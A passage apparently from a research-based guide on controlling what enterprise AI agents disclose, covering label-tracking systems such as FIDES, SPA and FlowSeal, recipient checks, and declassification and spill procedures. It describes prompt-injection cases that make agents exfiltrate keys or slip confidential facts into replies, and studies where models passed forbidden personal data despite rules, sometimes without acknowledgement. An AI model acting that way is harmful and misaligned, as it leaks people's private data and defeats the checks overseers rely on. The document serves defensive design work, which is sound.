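Copilot picks the highest label from a ranked list, whereas a join can combine compartments. Suppose the manufacturer made separate labels for HR and DEAL files, used them to control who can open a file, and ranked DEAL higher. A draft based on both kinds of file would carry only the DEAL label, so the finance manager could open text that came from HR files.

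Labels on some sources also don't carry over to the agent's answer. According to Microsoft, Copilot doesn't recognize labels on Teams meetings and chats, and a label on a whole team or site doesn't pass to the items inside it. The label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date, time or recipients, so the answer to "What meetings do I have on Monday?" can be unlabelled. The recipient list for the calendar holds at the plant is revealing because it includes an outplacement firm.

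### Which source a sentence came from

The join rule would block far less if software could tell that the HR file had not influenced the room number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as an open problem. For now, a system has to make the worst-case assumption that Sandhu made about programs, that every source may have influenced every output. Eventually everything carries every label, so the labels no longer help decide who may read what.

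The paper suggests three lines of research. Researchers could replace the all-or-nothing label with an estimate of how much an output reveals about each source. They could remove or alter a source and measure how the agent's actions change. Or they could trace a source's influence through the model's internal workings.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method related to the second idea. Software identifies the messages that influenced an answer, and the model writes the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. For the training room, the software would drop the HR file and the second answer would be Internal. The protection comes mainly from the rewriting, because the model can't quote a file it no longer has. If the software wrongly drops a source, the new answer may be worse,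 but it still can't quote that source. A little information may still get through, because the software chooses what to keep after the model has read the file.

### How FIDES keeps sensitive text out of the context

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that tries to keep the context's label from rising. It attaches two labels to everything the agent handles, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. The integrity label records whether the text comes from a trusted source or from somewhere an attacker could have written to, such as an outside email. Text that combines trusted and untrusted material is labelled untrusted.

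Suppose the head of personnel asks the agent to post the training room in the Internal channel and to send her deputy a summary of the HR file. With FIDES set to hide text by confidentiality, the task would run as follows:

1. The file store returns the training page and the HR file, with a label on each field.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the context, which is still Internal. The training page can go in. The HR file would raise the label, so FIDES stores its text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
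3. The main model asks a second model to summarize the variable. The second model has no tools, so planted instructions in the file can't make it send anything. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable with the label ⟨Restricted, {HR}⟩.
4. The main model proposes two actions, posting the room number and sending the new variable to the deputy. It has read neither the file nor the summary.
5. An ordinary program checks each action. The room number passes because it comes from an Internal context. The summary passes if the deputy may read it. If the model had tried to post the summary in the channel, the program would have blocked the post.

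This arrangement would also help with paragraph marks. The label on the second model's output is the join of the main context's label and the labels of the variables that model read, so a document assembled from several such outputs could carry a separate mark on each part.

Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what a variable contains. It can open the variable, which raises the context's label, or query the second model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The main model receives only confirmation that there is a request. The second model then extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar.

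FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a company could let a yes-or-no answer through where it would block free text. This exception is sensible for untrusted text, because a yes-or-no answer can't carry an attacker's instructions. It is riskier for secrets, because answering a question like "Is the plant closing?" with yes or no would reveal the whole secret.

FIDES also tracks only the direct movement of data. If the agent messages the Internal channel only when a certain name appears in the HR file, readers can learn from the message that the name is there, even if the message copies nothing from the file. Costa and colleagues accept this gap. They argue that closing it would in effect mean forbidding any tool call that could write to a less sensitive place after a call that could read something confidential.

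As with task limits, the final check is an ordinary program, not a model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model refuses unauthorized access 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 percent. But a program must check every route by which data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval of many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it ran a common network-testing command without asking. Planted text could make the agent use that command to send out passwords and keys.

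### How many tasks the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks in four settings, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Without the final check, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the check, none succeeded against either. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks, using the model GPT-4o.

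| System | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no check | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with the check | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no check | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with the check | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the check on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. The gap grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled the variables better. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks through confusion, but they still can't complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted.

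Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like the drop from 98.8 to 52.5 percent are unfair to label checks, because in practice an agent without them has to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes without any human approval. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and shows the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The model must also justify opening a variable before it does so.

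With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of the AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES, 35.5 percent for a basic agent with label checks and 24.3 percent for an agent that asked for approval of every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over all completed tasks (19.2 against 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 percent).

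Part of the saving comes from letting the user declare an email trustworthy once, so that an email with ten chores doesn't require ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no such shortcut for confidentiality. They prefer to have the user approve each action that would release private information, because whether someone may release it depends heavily on the situation.

In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a program tracks the labels through every step. The program labels decisions as well as data, which closes the gap that FIDES leaves. For example, if the plan sends a message only when a name appears in the HR file, the message gets the file's label. SPA also stores each result with its label for later requests, and the model that writes the next plan sees a description of the result but not its contents.

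The label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, and the program rejected about 53 percent of all plans. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. The checks prevented few additional attacks, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. They reduced the attack success rate from 0.4 percent to zero on the first test and from 0.3 to 0.2 percent on the second. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these tests barely cover delayed attacks, in which planted text stays in memory until a later request.

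Most of the plans that SPA rejected would have passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted data. In the FIDES tests, too, the system hid text only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The manufacturer's agent would mostly read files written by the company's own staff, so these results are little help in estimating how many tasks the agent would lose to the join rule for levels and compartments. The manufacturer could count them by running a trial in a record-only mode, like the one in Noyan's system.

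### Labels as sets of readers

A label can also be a list of the people who may read something. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read text based on both. Where the join of two levels takes the higher one, the join of two sets of readers is their intersection. If R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, an agent with documents d₁ to dₙ in its context may send its answer to an audience A only if

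A ⊆ R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

Each additional source can only shrink the set on the right, just as it can only raise a level.

This kind of label is easier for most companies to start with, because many of their files have no marking but nearly all have an access control list. In the FIDES tests, an email's permitted readers were simply its sender and recipients. The method also distinguishes between two people who have the same clearance but appear on different lists. Like the permission filter, it depends on the lists being right.

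Prudentia applies this test more leniently than a company should. It lets an agent send data if every recipient may read it, or if the agent decided to send it in a context free of untrusted text. Costa and colleagues explain that such a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional. That may be true when someone asks the agent to email a file to a named person, but not when the planner asks about the presses in a shared channel, having forgotten that two contractors can read it. A company that wants to protect against careless requests has to check that every recipient may read the data each time the agent sends it.

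### Retrieving only what every recipient may read

FIDES checks the readers just before the agent sends something. Bhatt and colleagues, who proposed the biclique rule for trained models, would check them before the agent reads anything. Under their participant-aware rule, the agent may retrieve a document only if everyone involved in the exchange may open it. With P for the set of participants and Uₚ for the documents that participant p may open, the agent may use only documents in

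⋂ Uₚ, taken over every p in P

An attack on email assistants led to this rule. An outsider sends an employee a friendly message containing hidden instructions. When the employee asks the assistant to draft a reply, the assistant follows those instructions, looks up a confidential fact in the employee's mail and includes it in the draft in disguised form. The employee sees an ordinary reply and sends it, and a filter that scans the draft for sensitive content also misses the fact. The participant-aware rule prevents this without having to recognize the hidden instructions, because the outsider may not open the document containing the fact and so the assistant never retrieves it.

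For example, the head of purchasing might ask the agent to answer a sales representative from the firm that services the presses. She may open thousands of files, but the agent may draw only on what he may open too: their earlier messages, whatever the manufacturer has shared with him, and its public website. It can therefore confirm a date from those messages but can't look up why the contract is ending. If he has copied in a colleague, the agent may use only what all three may open. The agent must also switch to a general-purpose model if the manufacturer normally uses one trained on internal documents.

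The rule can be too strict here because outsiders know more than the access lists show. The representative's firm has its own copy of the service contract, but he may not be on the list for the manufacturer's copy, in which case someone would have to add him before the agent could quote the contract to him.

The audience is larger in the planner's channel, where 43 people will read the answer: the planner, her forty colleagues and the two contractors. The agent has to leave out any document that even one of them may not open. It therefore omits the record of the service contract, which all 41 employees may open but the contractors may not. If the contractors leave the channel, the agent may again use every record that is open to all employees, including the four that point to the plant closure.

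The audience can also grow after the agent answers. Someone who joins the channel in April can scroll back to an answer from March. The company can hide older messages from new members, or restrict the agent to documents that everyone eligible to join the channel may open.

Channel Agent, Microsoft's assistant for Teams channels, doesn't follow the Microsoft researchers' rule. Microsoft states that the agent checks the permissions of the person asking but not of everyone in the channel, so it may summarize items that some members can't open. It warns the person asking about this risk, and administrators can turn it off. A warning is a weak safeguard in a channel of 43 people, since the planner is unlikely to know which files each of them may open.

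### Disclosure through tool calls

An agent's audience includes more than the people who read its answers. When it calls a tool, it fills in named fields and sends them to another program, whose operator can read them. Many applications show the user only the tool's name or a short summary of the call.

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what models put into these fields. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer. In most sessions, the working papers included a memo claiming, with varying insistence, that the process required these four details. The researchers had classed all four as forbidden for this purpose, and they varied how clearly the instructions said so. They ran 24 sessions per model, 120 in total.

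| What the instructions stated | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| No rule about personal details | 66.7% |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 60.0% |
| Do not send these four details without authorization | 46.7% |
| The ban applies to this purpose and recipient, and overrides any memo | 26.7% |

Individual models disclosed details in 20.8 to 75.0 percent of sessions. The models broke the rule in 40 of the 90 sessions that stated one. When a model disclosed anything, it copied an average of 3.25 of the four details. Under the strictest instructions, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, while the three Claude models disclosed details in 8 of 18 sessions. With only six sessions per model at each level of strictness, these differences are too uncertain to rank the models.

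The researchers captured the calls on their own machine, so no data reached an outside service, and a real system could still have blocked the calls. But the experiment shows why read permissions alone aren't enough to protect data. Every model was allowed to see the four details but not to pass them to an outside firm, just as the planner's agent may be allowed to see a contract's end date but not to share it outside the company. The two DeepSeek models disclosed details in 26 sessions without ever describing this as an exception to a rule, so a monitor that searched the text around the calls for such admissions would have missed all 26.

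Dong and colleagues recommend a program that inspects each field before the call goes out and considers where the data came from, its purpose and its destination. The readers test can do part of this if the company treats the operator of each tool as a recipient. If the agent asks an outside haulier for a quote to clear the plant's warehouse, the haulier becomes a recipient, and the agent may send only what the haulier may read. The test can't judge purpose. For example, a firm might be allowed to use the warehouse's address for a delivery but not for marketing.

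### When the rule leaves too little to retrieve

The obvious objection to the participant-aware rule is that it makes the agent nearly useless where people most want help. An outsider is allowed to open almost nothing inside the company, so the agent can use little beyond earlier messages when it replies to one. Employees routinely share information with outsiders, and are often right to. For example, the head of purchasing may well want to give the representative a delivery date that only her own staff can look up.

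Bhatt and colleagues address this with a consent step. If the employee reviews drafts before they go out, the agent may ask her for permission to use a document that at least one recipient can't open. If the agent sends messages without review, it must leave the document out.

Consent works only if the agent asks before it uses the document, and names both the document and the recipient. In the email attack, the employee approved the finished draft without noticing anything wrong. She would have been much more likely to notice a request to use a confidential revenue report in a reply about a meeting date. When the agent is working in a shared channel, it has to send the request privately, because a public request would reveal that the document exists.

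People who have to approve many requests begin to approve them without looking, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The manufacturer could reduce the number of requests by adding regular suppliers to the access lists of the few records they routinely need. In the planner's channel, the agent could instead post what all 43 people may read and send her the fuller answer privately.

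An employee can also consent only to what she has the authority to release. Bhatt and colleagues consider a user's own mail, where that authority is usually clear. In a company, people are allowed to read many documents that belong to someone else. The head of personnel may open the closure memo, but that doesn't entitle her to let the agent quote it to a supplier. The agent should therefore send the request to whoever is responsible for the document. If the recipient's label doesn't dominate the document's, someone with the authority to lower the document's label has to decide.

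## Declassification review and other changes of label

Suppose the purchasing staff need one fact from the closure memo, the deadline for ending the plant's contracts. Their label doesn't dominate the memo's, so someone has to lower the deadline's label before the agent may tell them. American agencies have a detailed procedure for such decisions.

### How the American government releases a secret

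Under Obama's executive order, agencies must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification. The official who classified it may declassify it while still in the same post. A successor or supervisor may also do so if they have the authority to classify, and an agency head can give other officials written authority to declassify. Holding a document does not by itself give someone this authority. In exceptional cases, a senior official may release information that still meets the standards when the public interest outweighs the likely damage.

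The order also automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value on December 31 of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt specific information on nine grounds, such as protecting a human source or a war plan still in effect. They must give notice at least a year before the deadline, with a reason and a new date or event for declassification. Most exempted records have a second automatic deadline at 50 years.

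Records from 2001 reach the 25-year deadline at the end of 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) recommends giving priority to two sets of September 11 records: 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reporting. The board advises the President and Congress but cannot release anything itself.

Any U.S. person can ask the agency that produced a document to declassify it without waiting 25 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. The agency can redact the document, blacking out sensitive passages before releasing it, though readers can sometimes work out hidden facts from the remaining text. If even the existence of a record is secret, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny it. A requester who is turned down can appeal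 within the agency and then to a panel drawn from several departments.

Many documents contain information from more than one agency, and the agency that holds such a document must refer it to the others. If an agency doesn't answer a referral from the National Declassification Center, a unit of the National Archives, within a year, the order automatically declassifies that agency's part of the record. At the manufacturer, the closure memo belongs to both HR and LEGAL, so both departments should have to approve its release. But the company shouldn't treat silence as approval. The one-year rule suits records old enough for release to be the default, whereas a memo about next February's closure should stay restricted if the legal department doesn't respond.

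Declassification also doesn't remove every reason to withhold a record. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* lists 137 entries that completed declassification between March 29 and June 30, 2026, and warns that they may still need review under the Freedom of Information Act. Likewise, the names of the dismissed employees remain confidential as a personnel matter after the company announces the closure.

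### Backlogs and machine-assisted review

In fiscal year 2016, agencies reviewed about 102 million pages and declassified 44 million, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report* (2017). Some years earlier, the National Declassification Center had faced a backlog of 400 million pages. In 18 months it reviewed 18 million of them and declassified 92 percent of those, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. At that pace, reviewing the rest would have taken more than 30 years.

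Appeals move even more slowly. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows that the interagency panel decided 14 appeals that year, closed 44 for other reasons and received 34 new ones. About 1,200 were pending. The queue shrank by 24 that year, and at that rate it would take about 50 years to clear. The 14 decided appeals covered 33 documents, of which the panel declassified 20 in full and six in part. Agencies had evidently withheld too much in many of these cases, although people probably appeal the most doubtful refusals.

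The State Department has gone furthest in publishing results from machine-assisted review. Jeffery Charlston, who heads its systematic review of old records, described the first results in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). Data scientists trained a model on human reviewers' decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997. The model's decisions to release were correct 99.29 percent of the time, and its decisions to withhold were correct 81.43 percent of the time. The department deliberately made the model overprotective.

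Reviewers then worked through a sample of the 1998 cables by hand to train the model on new topics and current sensitivities. The retrained model sorted all 121,536 cables from that year in 20 minutes. It marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued classification, and left 47,218, or 39 percent, undecided. In the 1997 test, the undecided cables were often ones on which human experts might disagree. Information from other agencies was also hard for the model to classify.

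If the 1997 error rate held for 1998, about 520 of the 72,891 cables marked for release contained something the department should have withheld. That rate is easier to accept because human reviewers were checking the results. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80 percent, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still check its quality, read the cables it cannot classify confidently and watch for new topics.

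Other agencies have published less. *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work* (The Week, 2025) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a technology conference in June 2025 that AI could scan sensitive documents before declassification. Baio, writing in The Independent, quotes her as saying that the Kennedy assassination files had been released "far more quickly" with AI tools than if people had read every page, but this doesn't show that the tools were accurate. The CIA demonstrated several declassification tools to the Public Interest Declassification Board in July 2025, but the board's account gives no error rates.

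A company would have trouble copying the State Department's method. The department had several years of recorded decisions about documents in a uniform format, while most companies have never recorded why they let someone read a file. A company could more easily adopt the option to leave a case undecided.

### Declassification as any controlled release

In computer security, declassification has a broader meaning: any controlled release of information from a higher label to a lower one, even if the source keeps its label. A login program makes such a release whenever it rejects a password, because the rejection reveals that the stored password is different. A ban on any flow from secret data to public output would therefore forbid password logins.

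An agent makes the same kind of release when it summarizes a Restricted file for a wider audience. Suppose the head of personnel asks it to use the closure memo to tell the purchasing staff what to do. The agent drafts a message for their Internal channel: "Please end all service contracts at the plant by February 28." The message doesn't copy any sentence from the memo or mention a closure, but it would disclose a date from the memo to readers who don't have access to it.

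The computer scientists Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands classify rules for such releases by four questions. The manufacturer could answer them as follows.

| Question | Answer for the message to purchasing |
|---|---|
| What may the system release? | The date on which contracts must end, without the reason |
| Who may release it? | The people responsible for the memo in HR and LEGAL |
| Where may the release happen? | In one message to the purchasing channel, and through no other tool |
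| When may it happen? | After the board has confirmed the date |

Answering only some of the questions leaves gaps. If the company settles who may release the date but not what the message may contain, the head of personnel can approve a draft that also mentions the dismissals. If it settles both of those but not when the message may be sent, the purchasing staff might cancel contracts before the board has decided.

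Sabelfeld and Sands also hold that a permitted release must not hide another leak. If a model is allowed to state only the date, the reason could still affect its wording, as the secret words affected the stories in Holtzman and West's study. Ordinary software can prevent this by inserting the date into a sentence someone wrote beforehand.

An attacker may also try to influence a permitted release. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a requirement called robust declassification, under which an attacker who can change some of the system's inputs must learn no more than one who can only watch its outputs. The manufacturer's agent would fail this requirement if a planted sentence in a supplier's brochure could make it add the reason to its message. To pass, the system must decide what to release, and to whom, using only trusted text, such as the head of personnel's request. The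 requirement doesn't protect the company from her mistakes, because it limits only the attacker's influence.

Lowering a label can also correct one that was too high from the start. For example, a reviewer can let the agent post the training room number after checking that the text contains nothing from the HR file the agent had also read. But the contract date does come from a Restricted file, so a reviewer can't clear it by comparing texts, and someone with authority over the memo has to decide whether purchasing should have it.

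### A person, a fixed rule or a model as reviewer

Persuasive text has no effect on a fixed rule, and such a rule works well when the output has a simple form. For example, a company could let the agent release an average salary for any group of at least 20 people, or a date from one named field. Fixed rules work badly on free text. A rule that blocks the words "closure" and "dismissal" would let the message to purchasing through but block an Internal notice about the closure of the car park.

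A model can compare the meaning of a draft with its sources. It would probably detect that the contract date comes from the memo and that the room number doesn't. But it makes mistakes, and it has no authority to decide that purchasing is allowed to know the date.

A person can have that authority and may know things no file records, for example that the purchasing manager learned of the closure yesterday. But people are slow and inconsistent. Charlston notes that the State Department's software has drawn attention to inconsistencies and errors in human review.

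These strengths suggest that rules should handle structured releases, a model should correct labels that are too high, and a person should decide whether to release information that is correctly labeled as restricted. The model should be separate from the agent that wrote the text. Cyberhaven, a data security software vendor, reported a test in which agents disclosed confidential material in 87 of 100 simulated publishing tasks. A vendor benefits when agents fail such tests, so the result is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work, but it gives companies little reason to let an agent approve its own drafts.

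### A checker that answers only "safe" or "blocked"

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, combine label tracking with a separate model in a system called FlowSeal. It protects one person's records from outsiders who deal with that person's agent, and works in four steps:

1. The system registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it.
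2. Whenever the agent reads something, ordinary software notes which protected records the text contains. Summaries and paraphrases inherit the restrictions of all their sources.
3. When the agent tries to write or share anything, an interceptor (a program between the agent and its tools) looks up the recipient. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks those to banned ones.
4. For any other recipient, the interceptor sends the relevant records and the proposed text to a checking model. The checker returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED, and gives no reason, because a reason could reveal something about the records.

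The checker never receives the conversation, so an outsider can't give it a misleading account of the request. The agent can't skip the checker because the interceptor calls it automatically. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorized recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof doesn't establish how often the checker makes this mistake.

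The test of FlowSeal used 105 simulated scenarios, each run three times, that disguised requests for private information as ordinary shared work. Agents given detailed instructions to verify identities and obtain consent leaked 43.8 to 75.6 percent of the protected items, depending on the type of attack. Agents using FlowSeal leaked 0.5 to 2.3 percent. They completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent under the best of five prompt-based defenses.

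The researchers also removed or changed one part at a time.

| Version of FlowSeal | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Without the detailed instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

In the row where the checker always answers BLOCKED, label tracking works alone, with every recipient unknown and no owner replying to requests for consent. It prevents nearly all leaks, but the agent completes nothing. Adding the model restores most of the agent's usefulness with no measurable increase in leaks, which is the best evidence here for using a model to correct labels.

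FlowSeal does much worse when the owner is willing to share. In a version of the test where owners granted consent if asked, it delivered only 32.7 percent of the information, while four of the prompt-based defenses delivered between 61.0 and 85.6 percent. The agent asked for consent less often under FlowSeal. A company that adopted this design would need a better way to get release decisions to the people who can make them.

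The checker's main weakness is paraphrase, especially when the writer buries a protected detail in a long sentence. It also sometimes blocks text that merely names a protected record. In a smaller trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leaks from 34.7 percent to zero, but the researchers counted only facts that appeared word for word, so the trial could not detect paraphrased leaks. They did not test prompt injection or secrets split across several harmless-looking messages. The proposed text goes straight to the checker, so an attacker might be able to plant instructions in it.

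Like any other refusal, a block can reveal that a secret exists, so the agent should not mention it to the planner.

### The daily load of review

Suppose the manufacturer's agent writes 20,000 answers a day, and 1 percent of them, or 200, contain content that their readers are not allowed to see. A checker that misses 5 percent of these 200 answers lets 10 through each day. If it also wrongly blocks 2 percent of the other 19,800, people have to review 396 harmless answers. At five minutes each, that takes 33 hours of work a day.

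In practice reviewers would have more work, because nobody knows in advance which blocks are mistakes. If people review every block, they must also check the 190 answers the checker correctly stopped. The resulting 586 cases would take nearly 49 hours, or full-time work for about six people. Two-thirds of the cases are harmless, which makes confirmation fatigue likely. If reviewers wrongly approve 5 percent of the 190, they release nine or ten more restricted answers and roughly double the number of leaks.

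Tracking labels before running the checker reduces the review work. Suppose only 2,000 of the 20,000 answers have a source that some reader isn't allowed to open, and these include all 200 that contain restricted content. The checker can skip the other 18,000. At the same error rate, it wrongly blocks 36 of the 1,800 harmless answers it checks, so reviewing the blocked answers takes three hours instead of 33. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because the agent wrote all 2,000 answers with restricted text in its context, which makes them harder to judge than answers written without it.

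The 10 missed answers remain, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the checker, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is 64 percent. The company should therefore limit repeated attempts. It should also not let the agent use the most sensitive files in answers for a wider audience, so that protecting those files doesn't depend on the checker.

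Not all of the 190 correct blocks need a human decision either. The agent can first rewrite the answer using only sources that every reader is allowed to open, and ask for a human decision only if the user still needs the blocked fact. That request should go to whoever is responsible for the source, not to a general reviewer.

### When access changes during a task

Labels can also become more restrictive, and people can lose access, while an agent is working. Suppose that at 2:00 the planner asks for a report on her plant's equipment. The agent reads the service contract at 2:05 and delivers the report at 2:20. Whether she learns the contract's contents depends on when the head of purchasing restricts the contract and when the system checks permissions.

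| Contract restricted at | Check only at the start | Check at each read | Check at each read and before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:03, before the agent reads it | She learns the contents | The agent can't read it | The agent can't read it |
| 2:10, after the agent reads it | She learns the contents | She learns the contents | The system holds the report back |
| 2:30, after delivery | She has the contents | She has the contents | She has the contents |

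A check at the start is enough for an answer that takes two seconds, but not for a task that runs all afternoon. The last check repeats the readers test using the access lists in force at delivery.

To run this test, the software has to keep a list of everything the agent read. If the test fails, the agent should rewrite the report in a fresh context without the contract. Deleting the sentence about the contract isn't enough, because other sentences may depend on it. The software must also run the test before any of the report appears on the screen, and before every message or tool call the agent makes along the way, because nobody can recall a sent email.

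Removing a person raises the same problem for every document she could read. If the planner leaves the company at 2:10, her agent may still hold a valid token. Tallam describes a proof by Parakhin that expiry times alone are the wrong protection at the speed agents work. An agent that makes v calls a second with a token that lasts T seconds can make up to v × T calls after its user loses access. At five calls a second, the ten-minute lease from the maintenance example would allow up to 3,000 calls. If the token expires after n uses, the limit is n calls, however fast the agent works. Parakhin reports a 120-fold reduction in unauthorized operations.

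A limit on uses has the opposite weakness, because an agent that makes one call an hour could keep a 20-use token for most of a day. A company can set both limits and end the lease when either is reached. It can also cancel access directly. Tallam mentions a protocol by Chen that sends out such cancellations within one second.

Raising a label after people have read the document is much harder. Under Obama's order, an agency may reclassify information it has officially released only if the agency head approves each document in writing and the agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing attention to it. Before a company restricts a file that forty people have already opened, it should also ask whether it can recover the information without drawing attention to it. Those people may infer from a sudden restriction that the file is important.

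### Cleaning up after a spill

A spill occurs when restricted information reaches a place where people without access can read it. Suppose that at nine in the morning an assistant saves the closure memo in a folder open to all staff, and a colleague notices at one. By then the indexing program has split the memo into passages, and the agent has used them in answers to eleven employees. It has stored a note in its shared memory that the plant needs no maintenance from March on. A cache holds one of the answers, and an employee has pasted another into an email.

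The company should close the folder first, because otherwise the next indexing run will restore whatever the company deletes. It should then block the memo's passages in the permission filter, without waiting for the index to update, and suspend the caches and any notes written since nine o'clock.

Finding the copies is harder. A search for phrases from the memo would miss the note about maintenance, which shares almost no words with it. If the system has recorded the sources of every answer and note, software can find every item that lists the memo as a source, then every item that lists one of those, and so on until it finds nothing new. Without such records, the company may have to delete everything the agent stored during those four hours.

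The trace will include some harmless items, because a model can have the memo in its context without using it in its answer. A checking model can pick these out, and a person can review the uncertain ones. The company then deletes the remaining items from the index, caches, memory and saved conversations, and restricts any backups that contain them. If it trained a model on the folder that morning, it has to withdraw that model. It should keep one sealed copy of the spilled text and the access logs, because investigators need to know who saw what.

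Deletion cannot make the eleven employees, or the people who received the email, forget what they learned. The company can ask them to keep it confidential, or it can announce the closure earlier. A message to all staff titled "Closure memo exposed" would spread the secret further, so the company should contact only the people who saw the information. The agent must keep withholding the memo from everyone outside HR and LEGAL, including the eleven employees, until someone with authority lowers its label.

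Finally, someone should use an account with the planner's permissions to ask the agent about the plant. If the agent quotes the memo or repeats the note, a copy has survived. If it only infers the closure from the four Internal records, the clean-up may have been complete.

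## Collections more sensitive than their parts

Even after a perfect clean-up, any employee is still allowed to open the four Internal records that point to the plant closure. Each record has the right label, but a folder containing all four would need a higher label because it would show that hiring, storage, machine maintenance and outplacement are all changing at the same plant. This is called aggregation, and it can arise in two ways.

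### Sensitivity from quantity and from association

Some collections are sensitive because of their size. The manufacturer's receptionist will give a caller one engineer's phone number, but a competitor could use the whole staff directory to try to hire every engineer in the company.

Other collections are sensitive because of an association between their items. Suppose one list matches names with staff numbers and another matches staff numbers with projects. Anyone with both lists can see who works on which project, including the team behind an unannounced product.

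Inference is a separate problem that can arise from a single revealing document. The company can decide how to label the folder about the plant without predicting whether a given reader will infer the plant's closure from it.

### Who may classify a compilation

American officials call their rule for such cases classification by compilation. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's executive order allows it only if the compiled items reveal an additional association that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

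Under the Department of Defense manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), officials should not classify a compilation merely because it puts a lot of information in one place, unless they can state the damage its disclosure would do. They may also classify a compilation at a higher level than the classified items in it.

An official with original classification authority must decide whether to classify the compilation, because derivative classification only carries existing markings forward and none of the sources has a marking for the new association. A 2017 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) explains when a compilation needs an original decision and who must make it, according to ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*. ISOO still lists the notice as current.

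Under the DoD manual, the official should first find out whether someone else has already classified the same compilation. The official then records the decision in a security classification guide, which tells derivative classifiers how to mark information on a subject. The entry must state what is classified, at what level and for how long. In urgent cases, the official can record the decision in a memorandum, but it must go into a guide within a year. Officials review each guide at least every five years.

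An agent can apply such an entry but has no authority to create one. The entries also need protection. DoD warns that a guide made up of unclassified entries may need controls, because the entries together can identify critical information. If the manufacturer wrote an entry naming the plant's paused openings, lease notice, calendar holds and service contract, anyone who read it could guess what the board had decided.

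The Department of the Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) puts the office that combines the data in charge. That office works through six steps:

1. It lists the data, the intended uses, the risks and everyone with a stake in the data. If a classification guide may need a new entry, it notifies the classification authority.
2. It ranks the risks and asks the people who requested the data what they need it for.
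3. It determines how sensitive the combined data is and sets a minimum level of protection.
4. It checks the planned uses against that minimum and draws up a data protection agreement.
5. It puts the protections in place and documents them.
6. It monitors them and certifies every year that they still work.

The owner of a computer system can instead certify each year that the system has a current authorization, that its risk review covered the aims of all six steps, and that controls are in place.

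This procedure suits a planned project, such as joining two databases. But when the planner asks what else will change in February, her agent combines records from four systems in seconds, without any office having decided to combine them. The manufacturer could still follow the procedure whenever it connects another system to the agent, because a person then decides which sources the agent may combine.

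### Why labels on single documents fail

Let ℓ(d) be the label of document d, and let s be the label that a collection deserves as a whole. Aggregation occurs when

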